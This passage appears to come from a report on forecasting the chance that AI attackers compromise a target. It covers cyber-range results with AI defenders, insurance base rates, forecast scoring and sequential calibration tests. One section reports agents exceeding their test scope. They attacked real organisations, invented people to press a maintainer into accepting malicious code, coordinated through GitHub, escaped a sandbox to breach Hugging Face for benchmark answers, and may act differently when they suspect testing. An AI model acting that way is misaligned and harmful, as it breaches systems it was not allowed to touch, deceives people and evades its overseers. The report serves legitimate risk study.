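| Hours | What happened | Runs still observed just before | Fraction still going afterwards | Estimated chance of compromise so far |
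|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Removal | 6 | 5/6 | 0 |
| 4 | Compromise | 5 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 6 | Equipment fault | 4 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 8 | Removal | 3 | 4/9 | 1/6 |
| 10 | Compromise | 2 | 2/9 | 7/18 |
| 30 | Budget limit | 1 | 2/9 | 7/18 |

The estimated chance of compromise within 30 hours is 7/18, or 39%. Treating the two removals as censored would instead give 60%, an estimate of the chance if nobody removed the attacker.

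The method requires the tester to fix the budget in advance and not adjust it based on how a run is going. An agent that knows its budget may also behave differently near the end of it, and if so, the estimates would not apply to a longer budget.

Bouke checked whether 102 evaluations of agent safety, published between January 2025 and September 2026, recorded enough to use this method. Seventy-nine either did not separate running out of budget from failure or did not mention the difference. Only 23 distinguished blocked attempts from successful ones, even in part, and 90 did not state whether the agent knew its budget. A second reader checked a sample of 30 and agreed with only 50 to 80% of the detailed answers. Even if every doubtful answer is counted in the evaluations' favour, none recorded everything the estimator needs.

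The same problem affects attack tests. The software behind *AgentCyberRange* records why each run ended, but the published 15% success rate for Claude Opus 4.7 on attacks inside a network excludes 12 runs in which the model refused to continue. An attacker using that model would also meet such refusals, so the chance per attempt is lower than 15%.

### What happened when someone defended the network

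Several of the eight ranges in *AgentCyberRange* have antivirus software or decoy services, and in some an AI agent defends the network by reacting to suspicious activity. The best system, GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex software, completed 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. It could adapt when antivirus software deleted its files, but the attacking agents repeatedly set off decoys and left warnings in the logs. The published results don't compare the same range with and without its defences, so they don't show how much the defences lowered the score.

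Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, did make that comparison. Their attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, and their defenders were AI agents running either the same model or a smaller one called alias2-mini. On two networks, the attacker had an hour to collect flags, which are markers that prove access. The other two networks were more realistic. On these, the score was the number of machines the attacker fully controlled, and the defenders had administrator passwords, a map of the network and a 30-minute head start.

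| Network | No defender | With an AI defender |
|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 with one machine defended; none with all defended |
| 30 machines | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 with one machine defended; none with all defended |
| Company network | 11 of 13 machines in 4.2 hours | Opus: 6 of 13 in 12.2 hours; alias2-mini: 11 of 13 in 4.8 hours |
| Two linked organisations | 16 machines in about 48 hours | Opus: none in 6.9 hours; alias2-mini: none in 4.7 hours |

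Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues summarise these results by saying that defences reduced attacker success to between 0 and 55%, but that range leaves out the weaker defences in the table. On the 30-machine network, the defenders achieved the zeros with firewall rules that made every server unreachable, and the score did not count whether legitimate users could still get in. The clinic can't protect its records server that way, because its doctors need the records.

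Detection time alone is a poor guide to the chance of compromise. On the company network, the Opus defender noticed the attacker after about two hours but never removed it. The defender changed passwords across the network, which made the attack take three times as long. This lowered $c$ but left $d$ at zero, so the attacker still won the race eventually. The smaller model noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, but the attacker took as many machines as it had with no defender.

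The defence looks much more effective in the result for the two linked organisations. The Opus defender detected the attacker after 32 minutes and contained it 16 minutes later. If 48 hours and 48 minutes were the true average times for compromise and removal, the attacker would succeed before being removed in 1.6% of attempts. But each time comes from a single case, and the comparison is uneven because the attacker had five sessions on the undefended network and only one, of under seven hours, on the defended network. In its first undefended session, of just over four hours, the attacker controlled only three machines. The smaller model also kept the attacker to zero, although it put its firewall rules on the wrong machine. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues credit that result mainly to protections the network already had, such as strong passwords.

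They also say their tests probably overstate how well defenders detect attacks. They had told the attacker to be stealthy, but it scanned and guessed passwords so noisily that the company network's monitoring recorded 6,192 login attempts.

### Evidence from real systems

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week test of AI attackers against a copy of AISI's cloud research platform. The copy had the same defences and detection systems as the live version, and the attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers had not known about the flaw and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

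A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event, while a more advanced system flagged some of it. This is better evidence about real monitoring than results from a range without defenders. But AISI doesn't report how many attempts there were, how long detection took, or whether the alerts would have led anyone to remove the attacker in time. The exercise shows compromise was possible from that starting point, but doesn't give a value for $c$ or $d$.

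Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a test in which an AI system called ARTEMIS outperformed 9 of 10 human participants on a university network with 8,000 machines. The result ranks ARTEMIS against human testers, but such a ranking doesn't give the chance that the system would compromise a particular machine before the university's staff removed it.

Two incidents in which agents exceeded their instructions give some idea of real detection times. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that AISI noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems on 28 July 2026 and contained the incident within about an hour. AISI had been running seven models on two ranges, and some of the agents had already carried out sustained activity outside the test, so the hour covers only the response. Bouke lists a second case, in which an OpenAI agent reached an Australian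 government statistics portal on 18 June and OpenAI detected this 54 days later, on 11 August. In both cases, the organisation running the agents noticed the activity, so the times don't show how quickly a target would notice.

### Why human detection times may not carry over

There is much more data on human intruders. Spey and Rogozinski (2024), in *A Novel Model of Cyber Combat*, built a model in which defenders have a constant chance of detecting an intruder at each step. They fitted it to a public database of past intrusions, separately for durations that victims had reported in days, weeks, months and years. The model explained 79 to 95% of the variation.

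The detection rate varies widely between groups of records, despite the good fits. The chance of detection is 25% a day for intrusions reported in days, but 23% a month for those reported in months, which make up about half the records. Even if defenders removed attackers as soon as they detected them, an attacker that needs 20 hours on average would finish before being removed 81% of the time at the daily rate and over 99% of the time at the monthly rate. The database also contains only intrusions that someone detected and chose to report, so it leaves out the intruders who were best at hiding.

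An AI attacker can work faster than a person, and the effect of that speed depends on how the defenders detect attacks. If each action carries some chance of an alert, an attacker that works ten times as fast will set off alerts ten times as fast. If detection depends on a daily log review, the same attacker will get ten times as much done between reviews. In both cases, the staff still need time to respond.

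To include the response, let $a$ be the detection rate and $r$ the rate at which defenders remove an attacker they have detected. The attacker loses only if detection comes before compromise and removal then does too, so with an unlimited budget its chance is

$$P = 1-\frac{a}{a+c}\times\frac{r}{r+c}.$$

Suppose the clinic needs 4 hours on average to detect an attacker and another hour to remove it.

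| Attacker and defence | Chance of compromise |
|---|---|
| Attacker needs 20 hours on average | 21% |
| Attacker ten times as fast, alerts depend on its actions | 44% |
| Attacker ten times as fast, alerts depend on the clock | 78% |
| Attacker ten times as fast, alerts depend on its actions, removal takes 6 minutes | 21% |

The clinic's detection rate for human intruders could also be wrong for an AI agent for reasons other than speed. Current agents are often noisier than a careful person, so the true rate would be higher. But a detection system tuned to human habits may miss what an agent does, and later models may be quieter.

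### When the defenders use AI too

The last row of the table shows how AI could help the clinic, because software can respond in minutes at any hour. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* lists three uses: automated response, strengthening systems in advance and improving detection. In the race, the first raises $r$, the second lowers $c$ and the third raises $a$.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect improvements in AI to help attackers and defenders equally, so that defended ranges stay difficult as models get better. If $c$ and $d$ both doubled, the attacker's long-run chance would stay the same. But in their own tests, Opus played both sides on the two more realistic networks and won as the attacker on one and as the defender on the other. The defender also needs permission to act. An AI agent allowed to cut off machines within minutes could cut off the wrong one, and in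 the company network test the smaller model locked itself out after about four hours. A clinic that requires a person to approve each removal would avoid some of these mistakes but lose much of the speed.

AI can also find flaws before an attack begins. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, from the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a 2026 pilot in which teams from nine UK government organisations used AI to search their public code for a month. They made 407 findings for £13,000 in tokens, or about £32 each, and fixed all the critical weaknesses. Other safeguards already covered some of the findings, and the pilot did not test attacks on live systems, so the number of findings can't be converted into a lower chance of compromise. If a similar search halved the share of attempts that get into the clinic's system from 2.5% to 1.25%, and nothing else changed, the yearly chance of compromise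 would fall from 9.5% to 4.9%.

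## How often will an AI system attack the target at all?

The clinic's yearly figures, 9.5% now and 4.9% after a search for flaws, are both based on 20 attempts a year, a number invented for the example. Even if testers knew for certain that each attempt succeeds 0.5% of the time, the yearly chance of compromise would be 0.5% with one attempt a year and 63% with 200. An AI attacker that never fails would pose only a 1% yearly risk to a target that it attacks once a century on average.

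The attempt rate must also use the same definition of an attempt as the success rate. Automated probes constantly reach any server on the internet, and the clinic's log might show 50,000 of them in a year. Multiplying that number by the 0.5% success rate would predict 250 compromises a year, which is far too high. The 0.5% applies to a full attack by a particular AI attacker with a stated budget, so only attacks of roughly that effort should count as attempts.

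### What makes a target worth attacking

Criminals who attack for money have a reason to try a target if they expect to gain more than they spend. This means $pV > C$, where $p$ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, $V$ is what a success brings in, and $C$ is the cost of an attempt. If $p$ is 0.5%, a human team that spends $5,000 per attempt needs a payoff of more than $1 million. With an AI attempt that costs $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the payoff only has to exceed $33,600. A clinic might well pay a ransom between those two amounts, which would make it worth attacking with the AI but not with the human team.

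William Altman of CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, makes the same argument in an interview with Snape (2026), *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn*. He says the cost of paying a ransomware team used to limit which targets were worth attacking, and that this was partly why small businesses were safe. He was discussing JADEPUFFER, a campaign in which a person chose the target and an AI agent did the reconnaissance, credential theft and extortion. He calls this "an early signal to weigh in pricing, not yet a trend of losses".

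The inequality leaves out the expense of laundering the ransom and the risk of arrest, which AI may not reduce much. Cheaper attacks also don't raise the attempt rate equally for every target. If criminals make ten times as many attempts but fifty times as many organisations become worth attacking, the average target faces a fifth as many attempts as before. The clinic would still face more attempts if nobody had tried to attack it before.

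Money matters less to other attackers. A state that wants one patient's records, for example, will hardly care whether an attempt costs $168 or $5,000. Access to models matters too, because a developer can refuse requests and close accounts, but it can't do either when someone runs a downloaded model on their own machines.

### Counting attacks by people

Forecasters can draw on four kinds of records, and each leaves out a different part of the problem.

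| Source | Numerator | Denominator | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' misuse reports | Campaigns that a developer detected on its own models | None that suits a target; at best, the developer's accounts | Undetected misuse, other developers' models, downloaded models |
| Incident-response and broker data | Incidents that clients reported | Clients, if the firm publishes their number | Victims that noticed nothing or went elsewhere |
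| Surveys of breaches | Organisations that say they had a breach | Organisations that answered | Unnoticed breaches, organisations that didn't answer |
| Insurance claims | Claims | Policies | Uninsured organisations, small losses, failed attacks |

Misuse reports give the best evidence that attackers use AI at all. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) cites one from November 2025, in which Anthropic described an espionage campaign against technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack "executed without substantial human intervention". But if Anthropic reported two such campaigns the next year, the increase could mean either that attackers had become more active or that Anthropic had become better at catching them.

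Counts of AI incidents don't measure how often an AI system will attack a given target. According to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), the MIT AI Risk Initiative recorded 179 incidents in 2023 and 453 in 2025. Those figures cover AI incidents in general, and they would rise as more people used AI even if the rate of harm per use stayed the same.

CNA's *AI advances coincide with sharp rise in cyber incidents, Marsh data shows* reports that clients of the insurance broker Marsh had 105 incidents in the last two weeks of October 2026, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May. If incidents were independent, this would suggest that the rate had risen by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.1. But a single breach at a shared supplier can affect dozens of clients at once, and two fortnights don't establish a trend. The forecaster also can't turn 105 incidents into a rate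 for one organisation without the number of clients.

Surveys have a clear denominator and can include organisations without insurance. But respondents can only report what they noticed, and they may count a deceptive email as an attack, though it falls far short of administrator control. Victims also seldom know what tools the attacker used, so asking them about AI would not help much.

### A base rate for the clinic

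Insurance claims come closest to what the clinic needs, because insurers know how many policies they have sold. Chubb publishes the number of claims per 100 policies for small firms, which it defines as those with revenue below $100 million in the US and up to $10 million elsewhere.

| Small firms in | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2.55 | 1.21 | 1.39 |
| Europe and the UK | 1.58 | 0.85 | 1.58 |
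| Australia and New Zealand | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.29 |

Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports a similar claims rate of 1.54% in 2025 for the cyber insurer Coalition, based on more than 100,000 policyholders in five countries.

Many cyber insurance claims don't involve a break-in to a server. Coalition's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) attributes 58% of its claims to compromised email accounts and fraudulent money transfers. One of Chubb's example claims involved no attacker and arose from legal demands over tracking code on the policyholder's website.

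Removing Coalition's 58% leaves about 0.65 claims per 100 policies. If all of these were compromises like the one the clinic fears, the average policyholder's hazard would be about 0.0065 a year, or a 0.05% chance in 30 days. The clinic's estimate of 9.5% a year is about 15 times the average policyholder's yearly chance. Without evidence that the clinic's server is unusually exposed, or that most compromises never lead to a claim, a forecaster should probably move the estimate a long way towards 0.65%.

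Insured organisations may also differ from uninsured ones, because insurers can turn away badly protected applicants and many small firms never apply. The Straits Times' *AI-fuelled cyberattacks drive claims surge at Japan insurers* (2026) cites a survey in which only 8.8% of small and medium-sized business owners in Japan said they had cyber insurance.

A claim rate gives the product of the attempt rate and the success probability, but neither factor separately. The clinic can therefore make a yearly forecast without estimating the attempt rate. But a stable claim rate doesn't show that the number of attempts is stable. If AI doubled the number of attempts while better defences halved the success rate, the number of claims wouldn't change.

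### How much should AI change the base rate?

The simplest adjustment is to multiply the base hazard by a factor for AI. Several insurers and brokers reported increases in 2026 that might indicate the size of this factor.

| Company and measure | Change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition, all claims | Up 3% | 2025 with 2024 |
| Coalition, compromised email claims | Up 30% | Late 2025 with earlier |
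| Travelers, compromised email claims | Up 57% | Second quarter of 2026 with a year earlier |
| Marsh, reported incidents | 2.2 times | Late October with late May 2026 |
| Sompo, claims | 2.5 times | October 2026 with the average for the year to September |
| Tokio Marine, claim notifications | 3 times | October 2026 with the usual number |

The Travelers figure comes from Digital Insurance, and the figures for the Japanese insurers Sompo and Tokio Marine come from the Straits Times report. The 30% comes from Woods (2026), in *Viewpoint*, which draws on Coalition's claims data. Woods describes overall claim frequency as relatively stable from 2022 to 2025, except for compromised email.

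None of these increases isolates the effect of AI. Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the US and Canada, told Reuters that AI could account for "a significant number" of the incidents, but she also blamed organisations for taking longer to contain attacks. Woods argues that AI is contributing to the rise in email claims because it can now do work that used to take criminals a lot of manual effort, such as writing messages and searching inboxes. This is plausible, but it applies to email accounts and doesn't justify raising the hazard for a records server by 30%.

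Claim rates also vary widely for reasons other than AI. Chubb's rate for large US companies rose from 9.4 claims per 100 policies in 2023 to 15.16 in 2024, then fell to 9.95 in 2025. The rate for small US firms more than halved between 2020 and 2022, which Chubb credits to better security. A forecaster who saw only the 2024 rise for large companies could easily have attributed it to AI.

Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, comes closest to estimating AI's contribution to breaches. According to Digital Insurance, Swiss Re found that AI enabled one in four breaches in the first half of 2026. Even if that share is right, it isn't enough to calculate the factor by which AI multiplied the number of breaches. If none of the AI-enabled breaches would have happened without AI, only the other three quarters would have occurred, so the factor is 1/0.75, or 1.33. If all of them would have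 happened anyway, the factor is 1.

The insurer Allianz has found much less AI in its industry's claims. AI is not among the top 20 causes of loss, according to Hinton (2026) in *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*. Allianz thinks this understates the problem, because most insurers aren't set up to track AI-driven claims, so they file them under older categories. Allianz may be right, but claims data would look the same if AI had so far had little effect. Insurers feared mass claims from attackers' AI agents, but in July 2026 S&P Global quoted an insurance market source as saying, "We haven't necessarily seen it so much yet."

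For the clinic, a factor between 1 and 3 would give a yearly chance of 0.65% to 1.9%. The upper end assumes that data from one October at one Japanese insurer represent a whole year at a clinic elsewhere, and that AI caused the entire increase. The 2025 base rate already includes attackers' use of AI that year, so the factor should cover only the change since then. Because the evidence is this weak, the forecaster should state the factor separately so that others can replace it.

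### Agents that attack without instructions

None of these records has a category for stray agents, and the best counts of their attacks come from tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers the incident that AISI contained in July. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet.

That is 8.2% of runs, and if the runs were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 15%. The models differed widely. AISI catalogued 19 actions, of which 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol.

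| Model | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Share | 95% interval if runs are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0–8% |

The runs were not independent, however. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents reused its accounts and files. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to one sustained effort by a single agent to insert malicious code into an open-source project. That agent invented people to press the maintainer into approving the code. The maintainer refused and AISI found no resulting harm, so the ten runs are closer to a count of attempts than of compromises.

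A second AISI result comes from a simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off, completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2% of runs. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they rely on. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, which is compatible with its one run in 35 on the live internet. These percentages include only completed attacks, so they depend on both how often the agent tried and how well the simulated targets resisted.

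Developers have disclosed other cases in which agents did reach real systems:

- OpenAI's models escaped a restricted test environment and compromised the AI platform Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a security benchmark. Snape reports that the intrusion affected internal datasets and credentials.
- Anthropic's models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).
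- An OpenAI agent reached the Australian government statistics portal in June, the case that took OpenAI 54 days to detect.

To turn these counts into a rate, a forecaster would need to know how many comparable runs stayed within bounds, at these companies and everywhere else. For the Hugging Face case, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. But the agents were exchanging messages, so this is much closer to one event than to 700, and it doesn't mean that an agent has a 58% chance of attacking someone.

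### From a rate per run to a rate per year

Even a precise rate per run would not give the clinic an attempt rate. Let $N$ be the number of runs a year by agents that have internet access and are capable of an attack, $q$ the share of those runs in which the agent attacks an outside system, $k$ the average number of systems it attacks in such a run, and $w$ the chance that any one of these attacks falls on the clinic's server. The attempt rate is then

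$$\lambda = N \times q \times k \times w.$$

| Factor | Invented value | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a year ($N$) | 10 million | No public total; each developer could count its own |
| Share that attack an outside system ($q$) | 0.01% | 8.2% in AISI's test, under unusual conditions |
| Systems attacked in each such run ($k$) | 2 | AISI counted 19 actions in 10 runs, but several had the same target |
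| Chance that an attack falls on this server ($w$) | 1 in 10 million | Unknown |

With these values, stray agents would make 2,000 attacks a year worldwide, and the clinic would face 0.0002 of them a year, or one every 5,000 years. Using AISI's 8.2% for $q$ instead would raise that to one every six years. For stray agents to contribute a hazard of 0.01 a year, as the forecaster supposed at the start, the clinic would need to face two attacks a year, 10,000 times as many as in the table, each with a 0.5% chance of success.

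The chance $w$ varies by target because these agents did not choose at random. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face to look for benchmark answers, and AISI's agent chose an open-source project to help it solve the challenge. A company that hosts material for AI tests therefore has a far higher attempt rate than a clinic.

The clinic's risk could be much higher if it uses an agent itself. Suppose its agent does 5,000 jobs a year with access to the records server, and in 0.01% of them it tries to get past its permissions on that server. That is 0.5 attempts a year, 2,500 times the figure for stray agents elsewhere. Each attempt would probably also have more than a 0.5% chance of success, because the agent starts inside the network.

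The formula leaves out supply-chain attacks. If an agent plants malicious code in a program that the clinic runs, it can compromise the clinic's server without choosing it as a target. The forecaster would have to add the attempt rates for the clinic's software suppliers, multiplied by the chance that a compromise there spreads to the clinic.

### Why the test rates don't transfer

Of the factors in the table, only $q$ has a published measurement, and the test conditions probably made it much higher than in ordinary use. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. The agents' assigned task was to hack something, and nobody had told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge seem impossible to solve without exceeding its scope, although AISI found that agents also exceeded the scope in some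 runs where they had everything they needed.

A forecaster can't correct for this by dividing 8.2% by a standard number, because filters that block hacking requests might stop nearly all of these actions or might miss an agent that ends up attacking a system during a harmless-looking coding job. To find out, testers would have to repeat the same tasks with and without each condition. They would also need many more runs, since at a rate of 0.01%, most tests of 122 runs would produce no cases.

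Whether an agent believes its situation is real could raise or lower the rate of attacks. AISI couldn't establish when the agent realised that its actions were real, or to what extent it believed it was in a fictional scenario. If it thought the maintainer was fictional, it might be more careful in ordinary work. But a model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested would be more dangerous outside a test.

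AISI says there is no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. That would be much more informative if we knew how many ordinary runs someone had checked. If a developer reviewed a million of them and found no attacks, the rate would probably be below 3 in a million, about a thirtieth of the table's 0.01%. With 10 million runs a year, agents could still attack someone in up to 30 of them, or up to 60 if the review catches only half of attacks.

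## Can these estimates be checked against what happens?

The clinic's forecaster puts the chance of a compromise this year at 9.5% using the assumed attempt and success rates, but at 0.65% using insurance claims. A year without a break-in would favour the second estimate by only 1.1 to 1, because that outcome has a 90.5% chance under the first estimate and a 99.35% chance under the second. A break-in would favour the first by about 15 to 1, but it is unlikely under either estimate. To find out how good such forecasts are, someone has to collect many of them and score them together.

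### How to score a set of forecasts

Good forecasts need both calibration and discrimination, and a forecaster can achieve one without the other. Calibration means that the probabilities match how often the events happen, and discrimination means giving higher probabilities to the targets that attackers go on to compromise than to the others.

Two common scores combine them. The Brier score is the average of $(q-o)^2$, where $q$ is the forecast and $o$ is 1 if attackers compromised the target and 0 if they didn't. The logarithmic score is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For both, lower is better. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, notes that the Brier score is strictly proper, which means that honest forecasts do best on average. If the true chance is $p$ and the forecaster reports $q$, the expected score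 is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2 = p(1-p)+(q-p)^2,$$

which is lowest when $q=p$.

In an invented example, attackers compromise 5 of 100 servers in a year. Four of the five are among 20 servers that run an old remote-access program.

| Forecast | Calibrated? | Discriminates? | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% for every server | Yes | No | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| 20% for the 20 exposed servers, 1.25% for the rest | Yes | Yes | 0.0419 | 0.154 |
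| 40% for the 20 exposed servers, 2.5% for the rest | No, twice too high | Yes | 0.0500 | 0.175 |
| 0% for every server | No | No | 0.0500 | Infinite |

The forecaster who ranked the servers well but doubled every probability gets a worse Brier score than someone who gave every server 5%, because of the 16 exposed servers that survived despite a 40% forecast. But the same forecaster gets a better logarithmic score, because the flat forecast gave only a 5% chance to four exposed servers that attackers did compromise. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, and a verdict of "secure" amounts to 0% if we read it as a probability.

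*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends reporting calibration and both scores, and warns against comparing Brier scores between sets of questions with different base rates. If 0.8% of servers are compromised in a 30-day window, someone who always says 0% gets a Brier score of 0.008, which looks excellent even though the forecasts give no information about which servers are at risk. It is more useful to compare a forecaster's score with the score from giving every target the base rate. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) makes this comparison for AI forecasts of prediction-market questions.

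### How many targets a check needs

Suppose a forecaster gives a server a 2% chance of compromise and a critic gives it 1%. If the server survives, the odds that the critic is right rather than the forecaster rise by a factor of 0.99/0.98, or about 1%. With 100 such servers, the forecaster expects two compromises and the critic expects one. The chance of seeing no compromises is 13% if the forecaster is right and 37% if the critic is.

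The usual calculation fixes two error rates. If we want at most a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a true 1%, and an 80% chance of rejecting it when the truth is 2%, the number of independent cases is about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99}+0.842\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98}}{0.02-0.01}\right)^2 \approx 790.$$

So it takes roughly 800 target-windows, each being one target watched for one time window. Detecting a true rate of 1% when the forecast is 2% takes nearly 1,000. EPSS covers far more flaws than this every month, so its developers can test its calibration.

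Often there are no compromises to count. If the true chance is $p$, the probability of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on $p$ of $-\ln(0.05)/n$, or about $3/n$. If a hundred clinics all get through the year uncompromised, we can conclude only that their average yearly chance is probably below 3%. To show that its own 30-day chance is below 0.82%, our clinic would need about 365 windows without a compromise, which would take 30 years.

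### What can go wrong with the count

Even 800 targets aren't enough if nobody notices half of the compromises, because a correct forecast of 2% would then appear to be double the true rate. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2012) faced this problem in *Success Rate of Remote Code Execution Attacks*, their study of a cyber defence exercise where sensors recorded all the traffic. They extracted 169 attempted attacks from about 3 million alarms, but they couldn't tell from the traffic which had succeeded, partly because successful attackers often used encrypted connections. To identify the successes, the researchers used screenshots that the attackers took after each one and notes by observers who sat with them.

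Criminals don't provide proof of their break-ins, so some compromises may go unreported. A forecaster can roughly estimate how many by having investigators examine a random sample of the targets that reported nothing. Suppose 10 of 1,000 servers report a compromise, and a close look at 100 of the other 990 turns up one more. That suggests about 10 hidden compromises among the 990, but anything up to about 54 would be plausible. The investigators may also miss a careful intruder.

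Some compromises are discovered only after the window has closed. OpenAI took 54 days to detect its agent's visit to the Australian statistics portal. If that were the average delay, and an undiscovered compromise were equally likely to be found on any day, only about 23% of the compromises in a 30-day window would be known when it ended. Waiting another six months would raise this to 97%. The forecaster should therefore fix a waiting period in advance and record each compromise under the date it happened. But by the end of the waiting period, newer models may have replaced the AI attacker that the forecast was about.

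Reports are also selective, because an organisation may disclose only what the law or an insurer requires. A group of organisations could agree beforehand to report every outcome, including "nothing found", but those willing to join would probably be better protected than average.

Targets that share software can have correlated outcomes, and so provide less information, just as repeated runs on one target do. Even with a correlation of 0.01, 800 servers are equivalent to only 89 independent ones, and no number of servers would be equivalent to more than 100. Holm and Sommestad (2017) report an extreme case in *So long, and thanks for only using readily available scripts*. They made 1,223 attempts to exploit 204 vulnerable machines in a cyber range, and 8 succeeded, all through the same exploit module. Treating the attempts as independent gives a success rate between 0.3% and 1.3%, but without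 that module the rate would have been zero.

A forecaster can reduce the problem by grouping targets that share a product or supplier, counting each group as closer to one case than to many, and checking estimates across different software and years. But an organisation may not learn that its programs share a component until an attack on that component.

Accurate forecasts can also look wrong because people act on them. If a forecaster warns 100 clinics that each has a 10% chance of compromise, and every clinic then halves its risk, about 5 will be compromised and the forecasts will look twice as high as they should have been. One remedy is to make each forecast conditional on the clinic's system staying unchanged, and to stop counting once it changes. This fails if clinics tend to patch because they have seen signs of an attack, since the check then leaves out the periods when compromise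 was most likely. Another remedy is to withhold a random half of the forecasts from the clinics and compare outcomes between the two halves, but few people would defend withholding a warning about a serious weakness.

The systems in most tests are easier to attack than the ones people worry about. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) finds no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI systems perform cyber tasks. Harder test systems would help, but a description of a system leaves out much of what determines whether an attack succeeds. In the cyber defence exercise, Holm and colleagues had classified seven systems identically on the three factors they were studying, yet attacks succeeded 5.6% of the time on one and 77.8% of the time on another.

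### When the hazard changes during the window

AI attackers improve within the period that a yearly forecast covers. Suppose the clinic's forecaster assumes a constant hazard and arrives at 5% for the year, which is a hazard of 0.00427 a month. If the hazard instead started there and doubled every 4.7 months, the doubling time that AISI measured for its time horizon, the probability would be

$$P = 1-\exp\left(-0.00427\int_0^{12}2^{t/4.7}\,dt\right) \approx 13\%.$$

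The integral is equivalent to 33 months at the starting hazard. In the first month, the chance of compromise is 0.43% with a constant hazard and 0.46% with the doubling hazard, so a forecaster who checks the method early in the year would find nothing wrong. In the last month, the chance is still 0.43% with a constant hazard but 2.3% with the doubling hazard.

The 13% is only an illustration, because doubling the time horizon doesn't necessarily double the hazard. On METR's curve with $\beta=1$, the chance of success on a 40-hour task nearly doubles, from 7% to 13%, when the horizon goes from 3.1 to 6.2 hours, but rises only from 50% to 67% when the horizon goes from 40 to 80 hours. If a server has no flaw that the attacker can use, the hazard doesn't change. The hazard also depends on how many people attack and how quickly defenders improve, and changes in either could outweigh the models'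 progress.

A wrong assumption causes less error over a shorter window. At the same doubling rate, the hazard grows by 16% over 30 days, by 55% over 90 days, and almost sixfold over a year. The clinic could therefore issue a new 30-day forecast every month and give the yearly figure only as a range. Checking is no easier with shorter windows, because each is less likely to contain a compromise, but the forecaster can pool the results.

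A forecaster should update an estimate when something in its specification changes. For the clinic, that might be a new model release, a newly published flaw in its software or a change in who watches the alerts. If attackers get in by a route that the forecast assigned no hazard, such as a supplier's update, the forecaster should withdraw the estimate and rebuild it rather than adjust the old number, because the error may affect every target the method covers.

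Most errors will show up only gradually, as slightly more compromises than predicted. Checking the record every month with an ordinary statistical test is misleading, because repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) solves this with e-values, which measure the evidence against a forecast and remain valid however often one checks and whenever one stops.

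A simple version for a 1% forecast keeps a running product that starts at 1. Each target-window that ends in compromise doubles the product, and each one the target survives multiplies it by 0.98/0.99. These factors are how many times as likely each outcome would be if the true chance were 2% instead of 1%. If the outcomes are independent and the 1% is right, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Six compromises in the first 100 windows would bring it to about 25, which would be a good reason to withdraw the forecast. If the true chance is 2%, the product takes about 770 windows on average to reach 20, so monitoring can still require many windows. If the true chance is 10%, it takes only about 50.

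*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) points out that a steady rise in the product is informative even before it crosses the threshold. The paper also has to treat overlapping forecast periods differently from separate ones. If the clinic issued a 90-day forecast every month, one break-in could count against three forecasts, so multiplying the results as if they were separate would exaggerate the evidence.

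### How well have security experts done?

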